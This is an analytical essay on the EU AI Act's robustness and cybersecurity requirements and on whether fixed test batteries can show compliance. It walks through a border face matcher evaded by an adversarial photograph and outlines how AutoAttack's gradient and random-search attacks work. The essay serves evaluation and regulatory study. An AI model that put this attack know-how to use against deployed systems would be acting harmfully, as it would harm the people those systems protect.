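# Fixed test batteries and the robustness requirement of the EU AI Act

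## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a handful of uses and puts few or no duties on most systems. "High-risk" systems fall in between, and companies may sell them in the EU only if the systems meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty to meet it falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

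There is still no settled way for a provider to show that a system is robust. For many ordinary products in Europe, a technical standard lists the tests to run, and if a sample passes them, the law presumes that the product complies. A standard for AI could work the same way, but a list of tests fixed in advance may not show much about a system that other people will deliberately try to trick.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1) and Annex I). Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). That list is closed and covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and border control.

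### A face matcher at the border

A face-matching system at a border crossing films arriving travellers, compares each face with a database, and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost exactly this system as an example of a high-risk use, because a match can lead within minutes to refusal of entry or detention, and the traveller has little chance to contest it. The guidelines are still a draft, but this example is a clear case. Software that only checks whether a passport is genuine falls outside the high-risk category.

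The matcher uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to give similar templates to two pictures of the same person. If f(x) is the template of a stored photograph x and f(y) is the template of a live image y, the matcher reports a hit when the distance between f(x) and f(y) is below a threshold t.

Suppose that the stored photographs come from old visa applications, and that one applicant had reason to think the police would want to stop him some day. Before handing in his photograph x, he changed its pixels by a small amount δ. The altered photograph x + δ still looks like x to a person, so the visa officer noticed nothing unusual. But the network gives it a template far from the one his real face produces, so the distance between f(x + δ) and f(y) is greater than t. When he walks past the camera years later, the matcher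 reports no match.

His photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that people often find such alterations difficult or even impossible to detect. Random specks of the same size would most likely not have broken the match, so he had to search for a change that did.

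Whether he could find one depended on what he knew, what he could change and what resources he had. Security researchers call a description of these a threat model. He might have had a copy of the matcher and been able to compute which pixels to alter, or he might only have been able to guess. He could change the photograph he submitted, but only by as much as the visa officer would overlook, and he could not change the camera at the border. The same matcher may be robust under one threat model and fail under another, so a claim that it is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

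A fixed test battery is a set of test inputs or attack procedures, with pass marks, that its designers choose before they see the system under test. A battery for the matcher might contain several thousand pairs of photographs, some blurred or badly lit, and some altered using attack methods already known when the battery was designed. The matcher could correctly handle every item and still fail on the man's photograph, which was not in the battery because he made it later, specifically for this matcher.

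For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this at borders. This human oversight would not catch a missed match, because the two people review only the matches the system reports.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change them, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

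Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues point out that it uses "lifetime" elsewhere, which may be a synonym or may cover only the years of operation. For consistency, they suggest borrowing from machine learning, where researchers often track the variance of a metric over time. A matcher that stays near 96% accuracy would then count as more consistent than one that swings between 99% and 93%. Some variation is unavoidable, and they leave it to standards and Commission guidelines to set the limit. Consistency over the lifecycle is hard to show with a test before sale, which covers a single moment, because cameras get replaced and attackers have years to study the matcher. The Act separately requires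 providers to monitor their systems after sale.

On measurement, paragraph 2 of Article 15 requires only that the Commission "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities. It puts no duty on providers, and the article's requirements apply even if no benchmark exists. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, unless "any other relevant performance metrics" covers it. This gap matters for the border example because Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem.

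Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Providers choose the metrics themselves. This affects robustness too, since researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on altered data. For example, if matcher A gets 98% of clean photographs and 90% of altered ones right, while matcher B gets 85% and 83%, B looks more robust because its accuracy drops less, even though it makes more mistakes on both sets. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", where a provider picks the metric that makes its system look best, and they want standards to guide the choice.

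Under the robustness duty in paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and the paragraph lists backup and fail-safe plans as examples. If a system goes on learning after sale, its provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs of later decisions.

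In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a narrow conception of robustness, built around technical faults and redundancy. They write about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, but the border example supports their point. A second camera helps when the first one breaks, but a second copy of the same matcher doesn't help with the altered photograph, because it produces the same wrong template.

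Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Systems must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a weakness to change what they do, what they produce or how well they work. The solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks specific to AI: tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The altered photograph therefore falls under cybersecurity, although most engineers would call it a robustness problem.

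### How far the two duties differ

Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes, such as a change of equipment that alters how images look, and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. Machine-learning researchers make roughly the same distinction between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds and the Commission's 2020 White Paper both put resilience to attack under "technical robustness". The 2021 draft of the Act moved attacks to cybersecurity, but a recital in the final text keeps the older usage.

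The division does not fully match the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity more broadly. Its definition of cyber threats includes accidental causes as well as deliberate ones. Yet under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

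Which duty is stricter is more contentious. Nolte and colleagues think the robustness duty is, because "as resilient as possible" goes further than plain "resilient". They suggest the difference exists because a provider largely controls faults in its own system but has much less control over outside attacks. This reading is sensible, but the wording supports it only weakly. "As possible" can also serve as an excuse, and a bare "shall be resilient" could be read as the stricter requirement. It is the later language about appropriate solutions that softens paragraph 5. The paper is also a doctrinal analysis, written before anyone had practical experience of complying with Article 15.

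The paper is more persuasive on a narrower point, that the law cannot sensibly demand complete resistance to attacks, because nobody can foresee them all and attackers adapt to defences. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, and Article 8 requires providers to take account of the state of the art. A provider has therefore not automatically broken the law if its matcher fails on one altered photograph. But the state of the art changes, so a list of attacks that is adequate one year may not be a few years later.

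Article 15 applies to systems, but most research on adversarial examples concerns models, which are only one component of a system. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. A battery that tests only the network would miss the effects of the rest of the system. At the border, for example, if the visa office's software shrinks every photograph on upload, it might remove the alteration before the matcher processes it. Or the network might do well in the laboratory but the installed system might do badly because someone set the threshold t wrongly.

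The five paragraphs set no thresholds, such as an error rate, a number of attacks to withstand or a maximum size for δ. The testing requirement is in Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand but does not supply the thresholds. This is fairly typical of the Act's high-risk rules. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and finds that most concern organisational processes and paperwork, while only a minority address sources of risk specific to AI.

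The face matcher is, if anything, an easy case. Gardhouse and colleagues give image recognition, checked against labelled photographs, as an example of a task that suits Article 15's concepts, because each answer is clearly right or wrong. An agent that allocates scarce housing has no comparable set of correct answers to check against. If fixed tests cannot show whether a face matcher is robust, they are unlikely to show whether the housing agent is.

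### Adversarial testing in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act does require providers to attack their own models, but it applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable large models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. To find and reduce systemic risks, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

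Article 15 has no equivalent phrase. It requires providers to take measures against adversarial examples, among other things, but does not specify how to check whether the measures work. Lawmakers did write a duty of adversarial testing for general-purpose models, so its absence from Article 15 gives some support to a provider who would rather run a fixed list of tests. That support is limited, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as a separate regime, and probably did not draft the two articles side by side. A provider also has to defend its measures as appropriate to the risks, and for a matcher that people have strong reasons to evade, that would be hard to do without trying to evade it.

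Nolte and colleagues found that Article 55 does not expressly require these large models to withstand accidental causes of failure, such as noisy data. The article also mentions "standardised protocols" and "adversarial testing" in the same sentence, as if the two were easily compatible.

### Who checks, and from when

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who does the assessment. For systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover everything on the list except biometrics, the provider does it alone through a procedure called internal control. For biometric systems (point 1), the assessor depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that has applied these standards may choose between internal control and assessment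 by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must do the assessment.

The border matcher probably comes under two headings, border control in point 7 and remote biometric identification in point 1. The European Commission's draft guidelines allow for such an overlap. Where immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. So a harmonised standard would determine both which tests the provider runs and whether anyone outside the company has to examine the matcher before border police use it. As of October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

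A "substantial modification" of the system requires a new assessment. Retraining the matcher to resist the altered photograph could count as one if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment and the change affects compliance.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended some of these rules. It revised the third paragraph of Article 43, on AI inside regulated products. Under the revised paragraph, manufacturers follow the procedure in their own sector's law, and a high-risk AI component does not by itself require an outside assessor. A new Article 42(3) adds another way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. According to the recitals, this route works only so far as the product's declaration of conformity under that law covers those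 requirements. Whether a declaration covers adversarial examples therefore needs to be checked case by case.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including the border matcher, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. According to the recitals, the delay was due to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Under a grace period, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling units of it without new certification as long as the design stays the same.

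## How a technical standard gives a presumption of conformity

Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, even though private organisations write the standards and no provider has to follow them. The standards matter because of an approach to EU product legislation that dates from 1985.

The European Community used to try to put the technical details of products into its directives. Member states generally had to agree unanimously, so negotiations could take years, and technology moved on in the meantime. In May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted the New Approach, under which a law contains only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve, and European standards supply the technical detail.

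The EU's 2009 toy safety directive, for example, requires that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, be too large to swallow or inhale. It gives no measurements, so manufacturers use a standard, EN 71-1, which describes a cylinder about 32 millimetres across. If a part fits entirely inside the cylinder, the toy fails. The manufacturer, a laboratory and a customs inspector can all do this test and get the same answer.

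Like the rule in the toy directive, Article 15 of the AI Act leaves the measurements to standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the AI standards as part of this same long-running process. Nobody has settled whether a face matcher can have a test like the cylinder used for toys.

### One standard from request to citation

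EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to go through the whole procedure. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to keep a documented system of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Meeting it does not show that a face matcher is hard to fool, but a robustness standard has to go through the same stages.

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to one or more of the three standardisation organisations that EU law recognises: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It sent its request on AI to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal then, so in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one for the final text. The new request covers Articles 15 and 17.

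Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Around 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A working group led by an association for small businesses drafted EN 18286. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

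ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Using it might have saved some of this work, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage risk very well in the ISO sense and still sell a matcher that gets travellers wrongly detained.

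Once drafted, a standard goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through the national standards bodies. The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage on 30 October 2025, about seven weeks after its due date, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18286*.

After the enquiry, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote. But in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that allow the delayed AI standards to skip this vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, which JTC 21 is to begin preparing right after publication, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. If an expert points out during the enquiry that a list of attacks on face matchers omits an important one, the first edition could still be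 published without it. If the Commission cited that edition, providers could rely on it until the second was available.

It is unclear whether EN 18286 took this shortcut. Its later catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, but "formal vote" may only be the name of an administrative stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

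At that point, EN 18286 still had no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission first had to assess it and then cite it, which means publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request, through an implementing decision that Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies as 2026/2274.

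Under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, keep it with a restriction, or withdraw it. A researcher who found that a test battery was far too easy could not object directly, and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

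### What the Commission checks

For many other laws, the Commission has relied on outside consultants to assess standards. For the AI Act it uses its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed for the consultants. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the criteria include these:

- Tests should be reproducible, and suitable for showing compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way.
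- The wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product. They should not concern the "economic operator" (here, the provider) or its competence or resources.
- The standard should be consistent with EU law and should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

The toy cylinder does well on all of these, and a fixed test battery would do well on most of them. If two laboratories run the same 5,000 pairs of photographs through the same matcher at the same threshold, they should get the same score. An instruction to "have skilled attackers spend two weeks trying to evade the matcher" is harder to fit into a standard. Two teams might find different weaknesses, and someone would have to decide who counts as skilled. If the provider tests its own system, the instruction also looks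 more like a requirement about the provider's staff.

So the checklist favours fixed tests but does not require them. Critics of fixed tests can also cite the first criterion, which requires a test to be suitable for showing compliance as well as reproducible. If a matcher can pass a battery and still be easy to evade, the battery's repeatability does not make it suitable evidence of resilience.

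The Commission also can't be applying the criterion about operators literally in every case, because it cited EN 18286, which is largely about how a provider runs its organisation. It probably did so because Article 17 itself puts requirements on the provider's organisation. Article 15 mentions organisational measures but is mainly about the system, so there would be less justification for a similar focus in a robustness standard.

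The second and fourth criteria are in some tension. Suppose a standard required a matcher to recognise at least 95% of photographs in which no pixel had changed by more than 3%. This would be clear and easy to check, but somebody would have had to decide that missing one altered photograph in twenty is "appropriate", which is hard to do without interpreting Article 15. The European Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also notes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make technical choices as well as "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of fundamental rights.

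In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the draft AI standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The Commission considers the exercise useful practice for its final assessments.

### What the presumption does and where it stops

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard, or to parts of one, "shall be presumed" to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

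In practice, the presumption changes who has to prove what. Without a standard, the border matcher's provider must show that the matcher is appropriately robust and defend its own choice of tests, attacks and pass marks. When there is a standard, the provider can instead show that it followed it, and an authority that disagrees must explain why the matcher still falls short. Lawyers generally treat the presumption as rebuttable, so good enough evidence can overturn it.

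The words "to the extent" limit the presumption to what the standard covers. Harmonised standards normally include an annex with a table matching their clauses to provisions of the law. A standard that required tests only on blurred and badly lit photographs might list paragraph 4 of Article 15, on faults and errors. A system that followed the standard would then be presumed to conform with paragraph 4, but not with paragraph 5, which deals with adversarial examples.

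The case is harder when a standard contains a fixed list of attacks and its annex lists paragraph 5 as covered. The matcher could pass, and a year later somebody could evade it with an attack that was not on the list. On one reading, the standard never covered that attack, so there was no presumption about it. On another, the standard covers paragraph 5 as a whole, so the presumption holds until an authority rebuts it, and the successful attack would be evidence for doing so. The second reading seems closer to how the annexes work, because they match clauses to legal provisions and not to individual dangers. No court has had to choose between these readings for Article 15, which does not apply yet.

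Using a standard is voluntary. A provider may meet Article 15 in its own way, but Annex IV of the Act then requires it to describe its solutions in detail in the technical documentation. The European Ombudsman observes, however, that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance. Providers of biometric systems also lose the option of internal control if they don't use the standard, and a cybersecurity certificate can replace the standard for only part of Article 15.

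Authorities can still intervene when a high-risk system fully complies with the Act. Under Article 82, if a national market surveillance authority finds that such a system presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

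If smugglers started selling altered photographs that got people past the matcher, an authority could order the provider to fix the matcher without having to show that the provider had broken any rule. However, someone would first have to notice the problem. Unlike a traveller who is wrongly stopped and may complain, one who gets through with an altered photograph has good reason not to report it.

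If the authority finds that the system does not comply and restricts it, Article 79 requires it to report whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard contributed to the non-compliance. This could reveal a weak test battery, but only after the matcher was in use.

### EN 18031, cited with restrictions

The Commission can also cite a standard but withhold the presumption from part of it, as it did in January 2025 with EN 18031. This is a cybersecurity standard for wireless products that connect to the internet, such as routers, baby monitors and smartwatches. New requirements for these products under the Radio Equipment Directive, which applied from 1 August 2025, concern harm to networks, protection of personal data, and fraud, and EN 18031 has one part for each.

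The best-known restriction concerns products whose users can choose not to set a password. The standard allowed this, but in Implementing Decision 2025/138 the Commission withheld the presumption from such products, even if they follow the rest of the standard. It also restricted the second part of the standard for certain toys and childcare products, because the access control methods might not ensure that a parent or guardian stays in control. In the third part, which covers equipment that handles money, it considered the criteria for secure software updates insufficient to protect financial assets. The passages headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption in any of the three parts.

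Under these restrictions, a manufacturer whose baby monitor let parents skip the password could no longer rely on its own assessment alone and needed a notified body. Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar rule for biometric systems. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, a notified body has to assess the system, but only against the restricted part of the standard.

The Commission could therefore accept a robustness standard only in part. For example, it could cite a standard that contains a fixed battery, but specify that passing the battery gives no presumption of conformity on adversarial examples. A provider of a biometric system would then need an outside assessment on that point. A provider of a system that screens job applications does its own assessment in any case, so it would only have to justify its own methods against attack.

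This works best for weaknesses that officials can see when they read the standard, such as a missing password requirement. They may not see a gap in a list of attacks until somebody invents the attack that exploits it.

### Two rulings on the status of standards

In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a dispute about a youth centre in Dublin (*James Elliott Construction*, Case C-613/14). The builder had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt as fill. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contract required rock that met the Irish version of a European harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret that standard.

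The Court held that it could answer because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to establish whether the rock had met the contract, so the builder could use evidence other than the standard's own tests.

The same reasoning might help a border agency that bought a faulty matcher. Even if the matcher passed every test in the standard, the agency could argue in a contract dispute that evidence from an attack not included in the test battery counts. The comparison is imperfect because the ruling concerned an older law on construction products, and the outcome would depend on the contract and on national law. Still, it suggests that a presumption that lets a product onto the market does not automatically establish that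 the product was good enough for the buyer.

The ruling also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of standards and check the results. Afterwards the Commission revised its template for requesting standards, wrote guidance for its officials, and moved citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It told the Ombudsman that it keeps improving its assessments partly to avoid legal challenges. Officials who want to avoid such challenges have a reason to prefer tests whose results they can easily defend.

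The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P), came in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated products. The Commission had refused because of copyright. The Court held that these standards formed part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

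A battery printed in a cited standard would be hard to keep secret. Providers could read the exact tests and pass marks before training their systems, and so could anyone planning to evade them. A standard could partly avoid this by describing how to generate fresh test images instead of printing a fixed set, but the method would still be public.

### Missed deadlines and the Commission's fallback

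The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver. They missed this deadline, and in October 2025 they set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026. Besides the option of skipping the vote, their emergency measures created a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

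At the start of December 2026, less than a month remained in the target quarter. EN 18286, the only standard published by late October, covers neither robustness nor cybersecurity. A provider preparing for Article 15 therefore had a cited standard for its management procedures but none for testing its matcher.

As a rough guide, EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to gain legal effect by 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply to the border matcher. Even then, providers would have no time to work with the cited version before the deadline. Skipping the vote might speed things up, but a technical standard that has to set tests and pass marks could easily take longer to agree than one on management procedures.

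If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications". It may do so if, for instance, the standardisation organisations miss their deadline, do not follow the terms of the request, or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirements and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same kind of presumption as a harmonised standard but, unlike a harmonised standard, they require a provider that does not follow them to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If a suitable standard is cited later, the Commission has to repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

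The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and to issue guidance if the delays left gaps, but it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would help a provider understand what the Commission expects, but it gives no presumption of conformity, so the provider would still have to defend its choice of tests.

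### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission's reply resulted from a complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The group said that the standards would have legal effects across the EU, yet the public could not see the minutes of JTC 21's meetings or find out whom its experts worked for. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to require openness and balanced membership, similar to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

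The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She noted that the Commission had earlier denied responsibility for the process and its outcomes, which was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the results, but maintained that the standardisation organisations are responsible for the technical content.

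On openness, the Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a fair objection to the ban, but a weaker one to publishing the names of experts' employers, which would not exclude anyone.

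There is little evidence on who dominates JTC 21. The Commission cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to work on standards full time. The EU funds some non-industry groups, giving the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these grants cover all their standardisation work, not just AI.

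In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency were still open. The Court had dealt with finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standardisation organisations accountable and that it subjected their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those organisations for more openness and made several suggestions, which the Commission is not legally bound to follow.

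For now, much of the debate over a robustness standard can stay private. If JTC 21 settles on a pass mark of 95% for altered photographs, the public will be able to read that number once the Commission cites the standard. But it may not be able to find out whether anyone proposed 99%, or whether those who opposed the higher mark worked for companies that sell face matchers.

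## The case for fixed, repeatable tests

The simplest robustness standard JTC 21 could write would give every provider of a given kind of system the same tests and the same pass marks. The case for such a standard is that a legal duty needs a test anyone can repeat, because otherwise the verdict depends on who does the testing. This argument holds even if the tests miss some weaknesses.

Suppose two companies sell face matchers to border police, and each chooses its own tests. One blurs its test photographs slightly and the other blurs them heavily, but both report 95% accuracy. The buyer can't compare the two figures, and the company with the harder test gets no credit. A fixed battery gives both products the same tests and leaves little room for the "robustness hacking" that Nolte and colleagues worry about.

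With a fixed test, a small company also knows what it has to do. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for requirements to be "clear, precise and actionable", especially for the sake of small and medium-sized firms. For a firm of ten people with no security specialist, "match at least 95% of these 5,000 pairs" meets all three criteria, while "an appropriate level of robustness" meets none.

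Fixed tests also help market surveillance authorities. When a provider assesses its own system, nobody outside the company sees the tests before sale. If the standard specifies the tests, an authority can later run them on the product and compare the results with the provider's paperwork.

Finally, a fixed battery catches regressions, which are things that worked before an update and fail after it. Suppose a provider retrains its matcher to cope with dim light, and its score rises from 4,900 correct pairs to 4,910. Because the pairs are the same, the provider can list those whose results changed. It may find that the update corrected the results for 60 pairs with dark photographs but introduced errors on 50 pairs showing older travellers. With new photographs each time, the provider could not tell whether the matcher had changed or the test had become easier.

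The JRC brief warns that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. Researchers have got furthest in image recognition, and two of their benchmarks show what a fixed test battery could look like.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test battery for natural disturbances. It uses 15 programs, each of which applies one kind of damage to the test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The 15 kinds fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Most have a physical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, motion blur from a moving camera, and frost from ice crystals on the lens. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

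The benchmark scores a network by comparing its errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. For each corruption c:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates on c at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

If a network gets 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of foggy photographs wrong as the fog thickens, its error rates add up to 300. If AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's corruption error for fog is 300/400, or 75%. The overall score is the average corruption error across the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

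ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged photographs. On clean photographs it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). Anyone who tested the networks only on clean photographs would have overestimated ResNet-50's advantage on damaged ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common test partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They also discouraged researchers from training networks on the 15 corruptions, since the aim was to measure how networks perform on types of damage that were not in their training data.

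A committee could build a similar battery for face matchers. It would probably keep low light, motion blur and compression, and drop snow if the cameras are indoors.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

ImageNet-C measures average performance, which is the wrong measure for attacks. If a matcher copes with 999 out of 1,000 possible changes to a photograph, its average is 99.9%, but an attacker needs only the remaining one. Robust accuracy therefore counts a test case as correct only if the system gets it right under every change that the threat model allows. With n test images xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ, and a set Δ of allowed changes:

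robust accuracy = (number of images for which g(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ) ÷ n

Here g(x) is the system's final answer, such as "match" or "no match".

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, defines the allowed changes, Δ, by a fixed limit on how far any colour value may move. Computers store each colour of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the limit is 8/255, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. For ImageNet it is 4/255. Another ranking limits the combined size of the change across the whole picture instead. Changes this small should not alter what a person sees.

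Even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can try every allowed combination. Laboratories run attacks instead and count the images that survive. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a package of four attacks from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

- The first calculates how the network's error would change if each colour value rose slightly, a quantity called the gradient. It shifts the values in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any that exceed the limit, and repeats this 100 times. When progress stalls, it takes smaller steps.
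- The second works the same way but measures error differently. When a network is extremely confident, the usual measure becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the first attack has nothing to follow. The second measure is a ratio of the network's scores, which avoids this problem.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, ignores the gradient. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 tries per image.

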